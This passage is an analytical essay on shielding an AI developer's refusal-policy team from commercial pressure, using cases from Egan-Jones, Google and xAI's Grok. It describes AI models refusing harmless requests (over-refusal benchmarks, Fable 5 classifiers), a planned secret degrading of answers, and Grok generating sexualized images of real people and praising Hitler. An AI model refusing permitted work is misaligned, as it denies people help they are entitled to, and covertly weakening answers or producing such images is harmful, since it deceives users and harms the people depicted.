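Egan told the relationship manager that he was worried about losing this important client. He then called the client himself, promised the rating that day, and said the manager was being replaced. The firm's rules prohibited this call because it meant the head of ratings was managing the client relationship.

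The committee met by telephone at about 4:30, with Egan and a senior analyst as its two voters. The analyst presenting the deal proposed BBB+. The senior analyst asked for information she considered essential to an accurate rating, and abstained when it turned out that the firm didn't have it. The rating failed with one vote out of two.

At 5:13 the client emailed Egan to ask where the rating was. By 5:17 Egan had become the committee's chairman and another analyst had replaced the one who abstained. At 5:21 the two of them approved a BBB+ rating without the missing information.

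The client was still unhappy because Egan-Jones had recently rated a similar deal two notches higher. It wrote "Surely you jest" to the presenting analyst and forwarded the exchange to Egan. The firm's policy required clients who disputed a rating to support their objection in writing, but this client sent no written support and nobody at Egan-Jones asked for any.

Egan instead told the presenting analyst to develop a new rating tool in light of the client's concerns. A third committee met on August 12, and Egan was again one of two voters, this time with a new colleague. The presenting analyst still recommended BBB+, but Egan and the colleague relied on the new tool and raised the rating one notch, to A-.

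By the time the firm's compliance officer learned that the voters had changed between meetings, more than a month had passed and the client had held its A- rating for weeks. The officer rightly warned in an email that the change could look like "shuffling people around for a higher rating".

The SEC found that Egan had taken part in sales and that commercial considerations had influenced him. Its rules forbid either in someone who helps decide a rating. The SEC did not find that A- was the wrong rating, and the higher rating on the earlier deal gave the client at least some basis for its complaint. The delay was also the firm's own fault.

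At S&P in 2017, commercial staff had to send their messages to the analysts through compliance. At Egan-Jones, the person who had made the promise to the client also voted on the rating, so there was no need to send a message. The committee rule worked at first, since one abstention was enough to stop the rating, but it failed because Egan could stay on the committee and the person who had abstained could not.

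The same thing could happen at an AI developer without anyone ordering a bad decision. Suppose the chief executive promises a customer that by tonight its accounting agent will stop rejecting date changes. An engineer asks whether these are receipt dates or approval dates, and nobody knows. If the chief executive can give the job to a different engineer, the change can go ahead without an answer.

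### A client too large to lose

Egan-Jones also broke the rule against rating a client that had supplied 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year. By August 2017 its forecasts showed that one client might pass that limit, and by the end of the year the client had supplied 13.9% of revenue. Egan-Jones then recorded the amount above 10%, $538,000, as a liability for "excess revenue refundable". The SEC found that the firm had no reasonable basis for expecting to refund the money. Egan-Jones issued at least 39 new ratings for the client between January and May 2018.

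The firm had no written procedure for a client that approached the limit, so someone had to decide whether to turn away the firm's largest source of income when the money was already coming in. Egan was the sole owner, so that income was also his own. A chief executive with a small shareholding would have less to lose personally but would still have to explain the drop in revenue to the board.

Egan-Jones and Egan settled the case in June 2022 without admitting or denying the findings. The firm agreed to pay a $1.7 million penalty and about $147,000 in improper gains and interest, and Egan agreed to pay a $300,000 penalty. The firm also had to bar Egan from taking part, directly or indirectly, in ratings or the methods behind them, and the ban would still apply if the company were sold. The firm had to hire an independent consultant to review its rules on conflicts of interest, and could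 not dismiss the consultant without written approval from the SEC's staff.

The settlement left Egan as owner and chief executive. Someone else now votes on ratings, but unless other rules prevent it, Egan can still influence that person's pay, budget and job. Removing him from those decisions too would have meant making him sell the company or stop running it.

In late 2025, an insurance company asked Egan-Jones for an unusually large number of ratings before the end of the year, so the firm asked for an exemption from the limit on large clients. The SEC (2026) refused in March, although it had given temporary exemptions to two other small agencies that needed time to find more clients. It refused partly because Egan-Jones mostly provides private ratings, which usually only the client sees, so outsiders can't easily spot a lenient one. Egan-Jones publicly criticized the decision, according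 to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026). An AI developer's customer exceptions are similarly private, which is a reason to be stricter about who can approve them.

On August 12, 2026, the SEC declined to register Egan-Jones for two more classes of ratings, asset-backed securities and government securities. The SEC had revoked the firm's registration for both classes in 2013. Egan-Jones (2026) said the next day that its existing registrations were unaffected, and Egan, still chief executive, expected to "address any concerns".

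This decision isn't a clear verdict on Egan's control. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative Proceedings* (2026), which opened the review in March, questioned when the firm had started issuing such ratings and whether its investor references were valid. It also asked whether Egan-Jones had the financial and managerial resources to produce ratings with integrity, given the findings of its annual inspections. The last question may cover conflicts of interest, but it could equally be about staffing or record-keeping. Egan defended the firm's resources in a letter, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability* (2026).

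### Google search and advertising

Google sells advertisements beside its search results. It kept a firewall between its search and advertising teams so that engineers could improve search without pressure from the people maximizing advertising revenue, according to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023), a Bloomberg report from the US government's antitrust trial. In early 2019, Ben Gomes ran search and Prabhakar Raghavan ran advertising. They had equal rank, and both reported to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

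The thread *Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, Fox and Thakur, 2023), a trial exhibit, shows how the pressure reached the search team. On February 1, 2019, finance staff wanted the team to raise its target for daily users in the United States and Germany by a few million, to match the assumptions behind other departments' quotas. Shashi Thakur, a search executive, refused. "There was a good reason our founders separated search from ads," he wrote, and he asked whether they could talk to Pichai.

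His colleague Nick Fox explained the dispute by comparing Google to a factory, whose revenue is the price of each item multiplied by the number sold. The advertising team controlled the price, and the search team controlled the number, because more searches meant more chances to show advertisements. The advertising team thought the search team wasn't doing enough to increase the number. But people may search less when a search engine is good, because they find what they want sooner. A team with a target for searches can therefore meet it by making the product worse, just as a team with a target for fewer refusals can meet it with a model that helps with fraud.

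On February 5 Jerry Dischler, an advertising executive, declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, because search revenue was well behind forecast. His email (Fisher and Dischler, *search revenue code yellow*) asked the heads of search and of the Chrome browser to each assign someone to investigate why searches were growing so slowly. Dischler also wrote that "we also pride ourselves in not asking our teams to worry about revenue", and asked the recipients to keep the message within the core team. This firewall was meant to keep ordinary engineers from thinking about revenue, but it didn't cover their managers, who decided what the engineers worked on.

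Gomes wrote early the next morning that search was "getting too close to the money". He was willing to help investigate lost searches but not lost revenue. That distinction is hard to maintain when the other side cares about searches because they bring in revenue. The emergency lasted seven weeks, and engineers from search and Chrome were reassigned to it. In another email that year, quoted by Search Engine Journal, Dischler wrote that the search team was helping to speed up a new mobile layout that would be "very revenue positive".

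Gomes still had some power to resist. After Raghavan complained that searches remained weak, the two met and agreed to measure the number of groups of searches instead of the number of searches. This was a compromise between equals, either of whom could have appealed to Pichai.

In 2020 Gomes left the job, and Raghavan took over search while keeping advertising. After that, a search executive who thought advertising had too much influence would have to complain to the person responsible for advertising revenue, or bypass their own manager and appeal to Pichai.

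Google denies that any of this affected search results. Its spokesperson, Peter Schottenfels, told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Star, that neither its advertising systems nor the ads beside a search influence the ordinary results. Gomes testified that he had written about turning off spelling correction to increase searches only as an example of "things we would never do". When a critic later suggested that a March 2019 update had undone earlier quality improvements, Google called this "baseless speculation", according to Search Engine Roundtable. The critic replied on Where's Your Ed At (*In Response To Google*) that the emails show advertising executives willing to push the search team around.

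Both sides could be right. Google's denial is about what determines the results for a given search, while the emails are mostly about which projects the search team worked on and how its managers measured success. A company can keep advertisers' payments out of its ranking software and still assign engineers to whatever raises revenue this quarter. The emails predate Raghavan's combined job, so they can't show that combining the jobs made search worse. They do show that the search team had a leader who could object, and Google later gave his job to the executive he had been arguing with.

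### Musk and Grok

xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which answers users' posts on the social network X. Musk founded xAI and controlled both, and in February 2026 he merged xAI into SpaceX, his rocket company. In June 2025 he complained publicly that Grok was repeating the views of the established media and said he was working on it. The following month xAI added an instruction telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. The company removed the instruction and apologized for what it called "horrific behavior".

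A larger scandal began around the end of December 2025, when X users found that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

CNN, citing an unnamed source, reported in January 2026 that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" on Grok and had complained about the limits on its image generator at a meeting in the weeks before the scandal. Around the same time, three members of xAI's small safety staff, including the head of product safety, announced that they were leaving. CNN's account doesn't show that Musk ordered the behavior that caused the scandal or that the three left because of it, but it is consistent with his public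 statements about other limits on Grok.

X first restricted the image requests to paying subscribers, which made a dangerous feature a paid one. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. On January 14, X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors that Grok had made, and that it refused to produce anything illegal.

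Revenue was probably only part of the motive. The Washington Post reported in February that Musk had been pressing staff to increase the time people spent using Grok, which is a commercial goal. But he has also objected to restrictions on speech for years, and he might have wanted looser limits even if they cost him money. Separating the policy staff from the sales staff would have made no difference, because the pressure came from the owner, partly out of conviction.

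### What may the chief executive decide alone?

In every company, revenue and policy eventually report to the same person, so no reporting line can separate them completely. A chief executive has to decide how much to spend on policy work and which markets to enter, and will sometimes have good reason to overrule a policy team that refuses too much. Asking which decisions the chief executive should be unable to make alone is more useful than trying to separate the two functions entirely.

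According to the SEC's findings, Egan promised an answer by a deadline, voted on a committee whose membership changed when it didn't agree, and asked for a new tool. The findings don't show him telling anyone to give the client a higher rating, so a rule against ordering a particular rating would not have covered any of this. At an AI developer, the equivalent list would include promising a customer a change to the model's limits, choosing who reviews that customer's request, and commissioning a new test after the old one gave an unwelcome result. It should also include dismissing the head of the behavior-policy team.

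A rule like the one in the 2003 Wall Street settlement, which barred a shared superior from direct responsibility for investment banking, would have prevented Google from giving Raghavan both jobs. It would not have affected Pichai, nor Egan unless he gave up one of his roles. Its main benefit is that disputes go to a more senior executive, to whom one customer matters less. A head of sales who also manages the policy team could miss a target over one lost contract, while the chief executive of a large developer would hardly notice most such losses. This advantage disappears at a small company, or when the customer is as large as the Pentagon. An executive further from the work also knows less about it, and may believe whoever explains the problem more confidently.

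A board committee such as OpenAI's can overrule a chief executive, at least in principle. But a board's independence depends on who chooses its directors. Egan chaired his board and owned every share, so he could have replaced any director who opposed him. Directors also meet too rarely to decide same-day questions, such as whether an agent may change a date. They are better suited to approving changes to the most important limits and reading about smaller decisions afterward.

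For those smaller decisions, the company could require the chief executive to overrule the policy team in writing. The executive would name the customer, state the team's objection and give the reason for rejecting it, and the board committee would receive a copy within a day or two. Under this rule, the compliance officer at Egan-Jones would have learned on July 31, rather than in September, that a voter had been replaced. The rule works only if replacing a reviewer counts as overruling the team, since otherwise an executive can change the outcome without signing anything. It also works only if the record would embarrass the executive. Musk complained about Grok in public, so a written record would have done little to deter him.

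Staff also need some protection if they are to object. The SEC recognized this when it barred Egan-Jones from dismissing the independent consultant on its own authority, though the consultant was there only for a limited review. A developer could require its board committee to approve any decision to dismiss the head of the behavior-policy team or cut that person's pay. When OpenAI dismissed its head of product policy in January 2026, this requirement would at least have given her colleagues an independent judgment of the company's reasons.

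Job security would not have been enough to protect the senior analyst at Egan-Jones, however. Nothing in the SEC's order suggests that she was fired. She lost her vote on one rating, which was enough to meet the client's deadline. So reviewers need protection against being removed from a decision as well as against being fired. If a reviewer asks for missing information, the request should stand until someone supplies the information or overrules the reviewer in writing.

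This arrangement does harm when the policy team is wrong. If its head refuses honest date corrections for months and can't be dismissed, customers and the people they serve suffer. The committee should therefore be able to remove someone for poor work, including unjustified refusals.

These remedies are more useful together than alone. Putting an override in writing helps only if someone who doesn't depend on the chief executive reads it, and a committee helps only if somebody can safely tell it what happened. At a company with a single controlling owner, none of these remedies is reliable unless an outsider can enforce it, as the SEC did at Egan-Jones.

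### When the chief executive is the protector

A strong chief executive can also be a policy's best defense. Dario Amodei kept two of Anthropic's limits despite the Pentagon's threats, though this badly hurt the company. A committee might also have held out, or it might have looked for a compromise. When finance staff pressed Google's search team for more users, Thakur's instinct was to go to Pichai, because only Pichai could have told both finance and advertising to stop.

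Egan had an advantage as an owner, because no outside shareholders could complain if he turned down a client. Egan-Jones says it warned about Enron, WorldCom and Lehman Brothers before the larger agencies did, and an owner who answers to nobody is free to issue such unpopular warnings. The same freedom let him keep an important client happy in 2019. Concentrated control makes a company's conduct depend more on one person's priorities, whatever they are.

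This is a good argument against making a chief executive powerless over policy, but a weaker one against the limits described above, because they need not apply equally to tightening and loosening rules. A developer could let its chief executive tighten a refusal rule immediately and alone, but require a second signature from someone without revenue duties to loosen one for a customer. Under that arrangement, Amodei could still have refused the Pentagon as he did, but he would have needed someone else's agreement to lift the restrictions he was willing to give up.

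The asymmetry would encourage some over-refusal, because a chief executive who wanted to reassure nervous corporate buyers could tighten the rules overnight, and the policy team could then spend months arguing to loosen them. An emergency restriction should therefore expire after a few weeks unless the policy team agrees to keep it. The chief executive could still respond immediately to a dangerous fault, but could not make the model permanently less useful to everyone for the sake of a few contracts.

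## How can a policy team learn from customers without taking orders from sales?

Even without pressure from executives or nervous buyers, a behavior-policy team can make a model refuse too much because the team doesn't know how people use it. This is the best argument against separating the team from sales. People who write rules without seeing real work tend to imagine the worst use of each request, because a harmful answer is more likely to make the news than a nurse giving up on a refused question. They also misjudge what is normal in jobs they have never done. After enough bad refusals, engineers and product managers stop taking the team's objections seriously, including the correct ones, and look for ways to switch off filters without asking.

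The team needs to know what customers tell sales staff about bad refusals, but not how much revenue is at stake in each complaint.

### How often models refuse too much

Models wrongly refuse many requests because a word in them sounds dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program. Training a model to refuse more of the harmful requests it receives often makes it refuse more of the harmless ones that resemble them. In June 2026 Anthropic reported this pattern in Claude Sonnet 5, which refused malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

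Claude Fable 5, released the same month, had much broader restrictions. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked requests for dangerous subjects and sent flagged ones to a less capable model. The question "What is protein?" triggered the switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, though Fable 5 later answered it normally. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. But the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Both figures can be right, because most sessions have nothing to do with either subject, so the average can be low even if people in some professions can barely use the model.

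Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains, however, that the company chose to block almost all biology questions at first because it judged that Fable 5 could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. Dianne Na Penn, one of its product heads, acknowledged to Fortune (2026) at launch that the model would block some benign requests, so ignorance of users wasn't the cause. The case shows how much a developer can correct by describing legitimate work in detail, but not that isolated policy teams refuse too much. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to allow specific benign uses, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier. In August it reported about 85% fewer switches on biology questions. Fable 5 still wouldn't help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, and Anthropic gave no figure for how many harmful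 requests the narrower classifier missed.

A developer's own over-refusal figures can miss such a problem completely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 compares how several models handled harmless and harmful requests about the same sensitive subjects in seven languages. The API is the connection businesses use to build on a model, and claude.ai is Anthropic's own chat service, which adds hidden safety instructions.

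| Model | Harmless requests refused: API | Harmless requests refused: claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely: API | Harmful requests handled safely: claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |

Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers, which is how Fable 5 could refuse only one harmless request in 10,000 even though its users had trouble asking about protein. The table also shows why over-refusal is a bad target on its own. On the API, Fable 5.1 refused no harmless requests, but it handled fewer harmful ones safely than Fable 5 did. Anthropic grades these answers strictly, and many that it marked down discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail. Still, a team whose only target was over-refusal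 would have counted the change as a complete success.

Tests that try to provoke mistakes produce much higher figures. *AOR-Bench* (2026), which covers models that process audio, found average over-refusal rates of 66.2% for Google's Gemini-2.5 and 48.8% for Qwen3-Omni. These figures don't estimate how often models refuse ordinary users, because the test consists of requests that sound harmful but aren't. Every model refused less when it was given a written description of the background. Customers can give a policy team the same kind of context.

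### Answering in part

A developer can also avoid some wrong refusals by giving the model more choices than yes and no. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI did this for GPT-5 in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They asked an earlier model, o3, for the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from a distance. The model gave full instructions when the request read like an engineering problem but refused when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", although both versions asked for the same information. OpenAI had trained o3 to judge the user's apparent intent, so the wording could make it too lenient or too strict.

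GPT-5's training instead scores each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it complies with the safety policy (*s*) and how much it helps (*h*), including by offering safe alternatives. The reward is *h × s*. Suppose full instructions for firing fireworks score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and general advice on fireworks safety standards scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favors the general advice.

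OpenAI also changed its written rule. The old policy required the model to refuse anything that too closely resembled advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The test is now whether the answer would make the harmful act materially easier, so the model can describe common methods of car theft in broad terms.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 anonymized prompts from real ChatGPT use. In a controlled comparison with refusal training, the new training made a model safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. They also report that it made answers substantially more helpful. OpenAI was evaluating its own method, but the test shows that a developer can improve a refusal rule using thousands of real requests without telling the researchers which customers sent them.

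### How developers learn from use

Ratings like those OpenAI used for the GPT-4o update are easy to collect, but they also penalize correct refusals. OpenAI's job notice *Agent Post-Training, Personality* also asks staff to study which model behaviors create "trust, satisfaction, continued use, and successful outcomes". Successful outcomes show whether the model did the job, but continued use is a commercial signal, close to what a sales department calls retention. A team that trains a model to increase continued use is pursuing a business target even if it never talks to anyone in sales.

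Anthropic's Clio system finds patterns in conversations without staff having to read each one. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how an AI model extracts what each user asked for, leaving out identifying details, and Clio then groups similar conversations. Clio drops small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations, and uses AI to check the summaries of the remaining groups for private information. A policy team could use this system to learn that many people ask about medicine doses without learning which hospital they work for.

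Clio's main weakness for refusal policy is that it drops small groups of conversations, and rare work disappears with them. A few scientists studying one genetic disorder might never show up. Counting conversations also gives more weight to heavy users, many of whom work for large customers, so even this method isn't completely free of commercial influence. Personal details could also slip through several stages of the privacy protection, as Anthropic's paper *Clio* (2024) acknowledges, and *CLIOPATRA* is about extracting private information from such summaries.

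Developers can also sample conversations to answer a specific question. To check Fable 5.1, Anthropic took cybersecurity conversations from two earlier models and had an AI grader pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's did, though more than Opus 5's. This method measures how often real work is wrongly blocked, and it doesn't depend on which customers complain. But if the policy misclassifies defensive work, a grader that applies the policy will make the same mistake.

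The public can comment on written rules. OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes to the Model Spec since 2024. Feedback forms mostly attract people who already care about the rules, so OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries for *Collective alignment* (2025). Each person ranked four possible answers to each of at least five prompts, and an AI model ranked the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

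OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals and deferred or rejected others. It had chosen the prompts, participants had to read English, and they judged answers without weighing wider effects such as mass political persuasion. The method is better for learning what the public thinks of contested speech than for discovering that a model obstructs nurses. Although the survey wasn't a commercial signal, business plans could still influence which proposals OpenAI adopted, because its internal review weighed participants' preferences alongside "product or behavior changes already in flight".

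Expert panels can provide information that surveys lack, such as which questions are normal in a laboratory and which details would really help an attacker. They know less about what ordinary users ask. The developer also chooses the members and can announce its plans before consulting them, as OpenAI did with adult content.

### Facts about use and commercial stakes

None of these methods reliably shows why a particular refusal mattered to someone's work. To learn that, the team has to hear from the person or their employer, and such messages often mention money. In September 2026 Joseph Perla, a company founder, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards kept intervening (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). A policy team can check whether the interventions were justified. The prospect of losing users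 doesn't help it decide, because people can also leave over a correct refusal. Anthropic had just changed its safeguards so that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Outsiders can't tell whether mistaken interventions or unhappy customers influenced that change more.

Facts about use are what someone asked, how the model responded and what happened next, as in "the model refuses nurses' questions about doses". Commercial stakes are what the developer could gain or lose, as in "we will lose the account".

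Some customer statements contain both useful evidence and commercial pressure. The number of people a refusal affects is a good reason to fix it sooner, but the team could also infer the rough size of the contract from it, so the team should estimate the number from its own samples. A deadline matters if a hospital is opening a ward on Monday, but not if a contract expires that day. "Your competitor allows this" could mean that refusing prevents little harm because the answer is available elsewhere, but it is also a standard sales argument. The team can test competitors' models itself instead of relying on a salesperson.

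### A channel for requests

Compliance staff at S&P screened the sales team's emails to analysts, but the analysts kept getting reminders of what a refusal would cost. An AI developer could avoid this by not forwarding emails to its policy team. Instead, customers, users and salespeople would all fill in the same form, giving the exact request, the model's response, the purpose of the work, and who could be hurt if the model complied.

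Before customer feedback reached the policy team, an intake clerk who works for neither that team nor sales would remove the customer's name, the contract value, the renewal date and any other reference to revenue. This is easier when the feedback arrives on a form with fixed fields than in a persuasive email. The team would send follow-up questions through the clerk. To understand an unfamiliar job, the team could choose and interview people who do it, without the account manager, much as a medical liaison can learn from doctors without selling to them.

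All requests would join one queue. The team would start with the refusals that do the most harm, whether the person affected uses a free account or works for the largest customer. It would then decide what mistake, if any, the model had made. If the model had misapplied a rule, engineers would fix the error for everyone. If the rule itself was wrong, the team would propose a new one. If an answer was safe only for certain people, those people could apply for access to it under published criteria.

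Anthropic already has a channel of the last kind for security work. Helton, a security researcher, ran into its cyber restrictions, filled in the form and got approval a few days later, so a written process can be fast. The approval covered work that could serve attack or defense, but not writing ransomware (Helton, *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*). Anthropic has since expanded its verification programs. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply through them for Mythos, the version with fewer restrictions (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

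The security program isn't completely separate from sales, though. Anthropic says organizations that use the API or the Enterprise plan can apply for any of the program's three levels of access, while customers on other plans qualify for only one. In its application form, *Cyber Use Case*, Anthropic told organizations with "zero data retention", whose conversations it doesn't keep, to contact their sales representative. Both rules may have good security reasons, since misuse is harder to detect without records. But the second rule sends requests about refusals to a salesperson who wants to keep the account. The clerk should receive those requests instead.

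The developer should publish its reasons for each decision, without identifying the customer. Users must also be able to see that a refusal has happened, because otherwise they can't report mistaken ones. Anthropic had planned for Fable 5 to secretly give worse answers to some requests about developing advanced AI models. After an outcry, it made the switch to another model visible, said the API would return a reason, and called its original plan "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic had argued for secrecy on the grounds that people can probe visible safeguards for weaknesses. To limit that risk, the published reasons should explain the rule but not how a classifier detects violations.

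Customers also need a right of appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision. On OpenAI's forum, a security researcher complained of being unable to get into the company's access program even though the identity check had succeeded. The researcher wrote that support staff had no way to escalate the case (*"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*). One complaint doesn't show how common this problem is, but a customer who has no way to appeal has a reason to ask a salesperson to step in.

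An appeal could present new evidence or argue that the team had misread its own rule, but it couldn't mention revenue. The account manager could still tell senior executives what a refusal would cost, and an executive who wanted to overrule the team would have to do so in writing. Employees should be able to appeal too, because a tax office that would suffer from a looser accounting rule won't know that anyone has requested one and so can't object.

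### Two requests

Suppose a hospital group and an accounting customer both complain, and their account managers submit the forms.

| | Hospital group | Accounting customer |
|---|---|---|
| What the account manager wrote | Nurses can't get doses. The $4 million contract renews in June, and they are talking to a competitor. | The agent fails to update date fields. Our biggest finance customer is furious. |
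| What the policy team receives | 60 refused questions about the maximum dose of common medicines, with the model's replies. The nurses looked up the answers in a reference book. | 80 refusals to change a date, with the records involved: 50 receipts entered late and 30 managers' approvals. |

The policy team finds that its rules already allow the nurses' questions. It samples similar conversations and sees that small clinics and people caring for relatives get the same refusals. A pharmacist confirms that the answers are in standard references. Some people who ask about maximum doses may be planning to harm themselves, so the team writes training examples in which the model answers ordinary questions but responds differently to someone in distress. It tests the model on both kinds of conversation before release. The change also helps the small clinics, which never complained.

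The records attached to the accounting request let the team tell late receipts from changed approval dates, so it fixes the 50 receipts and rejects the 30 approvals. For the approvals, the agent can instead add a note that explains any correction and carries the current date.

The customer appeals, saying that some managers had approved the expenses orally and only the paperwork was late. This is new evidence and deserves an answer. The reviewer lets the agent record a manager's statement about the earlier approval, along with the date of the statement, but the agent still can't overwrite the original date. The customer may leave anyway, in which case the developer loses money because of a correct refusal, and no channel can prevent that without weakening the rule.

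### Where the channel could fail

The policy team will sometimes guess who the customer is. Few organizations analyze classified intelligence, and an unusual product can identify its maker. Removing the contract value still helps, because a team that recognizes a customer may not know when the contract expires or whether the customer has threatened to leave. The team should also have to give a reason for its decision that would apply to any customer doing the same work. If it can't write the reason without describing one company, it is probably doing that company a favor.

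Large accounts can also supply better evidence. A bank can assign staff to collect 80 examples and a lawyer to explain them, while a bookkeeper working alone may send one angry sentence. The bank would have an advantage even if the queue were anonymous. The team can reduce this advantage by looking for more examples itself when a short complaint seems plausible, as Anthropic did when it sampled defensive security work. But the team can't sample conversations that the developer doesn't keep, and summaries like Clio's may omit small groups of specialists.

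Someone has to look for those specialists. Anthropic runs a grant program for research on rare diseases, and projects that might trigger its biology classifiers may be eligible for exemptions. The researchers receive credits to use the models, so their spending isn't the reason for any exemption. A policy team could similarly reserve some of its time for requests from people who bring in little or no revenue.

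Account managers may also coach customers, as Parke-Davis's representatives prompted doctors. Original conversations are harder to fake than summaries, but customers can stage them too, so the team should check whether the problem also occurs in conversations that no one submitted. These checks take time, and if honest corrections wait for months, salespeople will have a good excuse to bypass the queue. The developer needs to hire enough reviewers to keep the wait short, even though much of their work will be turning down customers' requests.

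## What would separation consist of at an AI developer?

A request queue protects the behavior-policy team only if salespeople and executives can't go around it. That depends on who manages the team, who pays it and who can overrule it. Researchers have published several plans for independent checks inside AI companies, but these mostly concern catastrophic risks and don't explain how to keep sales staff from influencing refusal policy. Most of the rules a developer would need are therefore extrapolations from those used at banks, rating agencies and drug companies.

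### Published proposals for internal checks

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts a model that many banks use to divide responsibility for risk. Researchers and product managers form the first line, which builds the product and manages its risks. Risk, legal and compliance staff form the second line, which supports the first and challenges its decisions. The third line is internal audit, a team independent of management that tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

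The behavior-policy team has no obvious place in this model. Writing refusal rules is part of building the product, but judging whether an AI model follows them is a second-line check. Schuett tentatively advises against giving second-line duties to policy, ethics or safety teams, which rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. Critics of the three-lines model also complain that second-line staff often work too closely with people seeking profits and come to share their attitude to risk. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three-lines model reduces risk. A developer could adopt all three lines and still let a manager with a launch deadline control its refusal rules.

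Schuett (2023) argues for the third line in more detail in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Auditors could look for flaws in a developer's tests, give directors information that hasn't passed through executives, and hear from whistleblowers. The drawbacks are that audits slow people down, executives can find informal ways to influence auditors, and the results depend on the auditors' skill. Schuett's auditors would also be checking whether risk management works, so they could confirm that the developer followed its procedure for changing a refusal rule but never ask whether a customer had prompted the change.

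*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to refusal policy. It lists refusal systems, release gates and override controls as things to audit, and suggests unscheduled reviews of six to eight weeks when a model's refusals drift or a launch goes ahead without the required safety approval. But its main concern is also catastrophic risk, and an audit usually comes after the decision, so auditors might discover in June that a product manager had switched off the accounting agent's filter in April.

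A board that decides in advance would avoid that delay. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for AI systems that developers use internally. One team would test each new system, and an independent board would read the results and decide whether staff could use it and for what. Product and sales staff might get limited access or none. Stix and colleagues think outside experts would have fewer conflicts of interest than employees, but they warn that a company may be able to disband or overrule such a board.

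The board was designed to prevent AI from escaping human control or helping a few people to seize power, so it would have no say over what customers' models refuse. It would also be better suited to a few large decisions a year than to the many small ones that make up refusal policy. Separating the people who run the tests from the people who decide would still be useful at the launch gate.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, comes closest to a rule on reporting lines. Developers that sign it agree to manage systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The executive who monitors those risks must not also run the business activities that may produce them. The code gives research and product development as examples of such activities but doesn't mention sales, so it is unclear whether a head of sales could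 hold the job. The code doesn't cover ordinary refusal rules such as the one on expense dates.

### Managers, pay and budget

The rule on reporting lines could bar anyone with a sales target or a launch date to meet from directing, assessing or dismissing the head of the behavior-policy team. The head would report to the chief executive on daily matters and could take disputes to a committee of the board. This rule is hard to follow if the developer wants the team close to research, because research managers have launch dates too. The team could still sit beside the post-training engineers and report to someone else. The rule should also state who sets the team's weekly work. Parke-Davis's medical liaisons officially reported to the medical side, but the sales units directed their daily work.

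The pay rule would ban bonuses tied to sales, renewals, user numbers or the refusal rate. Policy staff might not get such bonuses even without the rule, but their company shares are a much harder problem.

The board committee would approve the team's headcount and computing power each year without advice from sales, and would have to consent to any later cut. Under the European code, boards should oversee the resources of the staff responsible for systemic risk, including people, money, information and computing power. A policy team needs far more computing power to test a large model than a bank analyst needs to downgrade a stock. Because the company could use the same chips to serve paying customers, the team's share is likely to shrink whenever business is good. The company should therefore guarantee a fixed amount of testing for every release.

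The company would write down in advance how it evaluates the team's members, and sales staff would take no part in the evaluations. Product managers, whose launches the team delays, are harder to exclude because they know whether a rule works in practice. They could submit evidence of specific mistakes, such as a rule that blocked honest date corrections, without scoring the team's members. The board committee would have to approve dismissing the team's head, and the company would have to record why it took any reviewer off a case.

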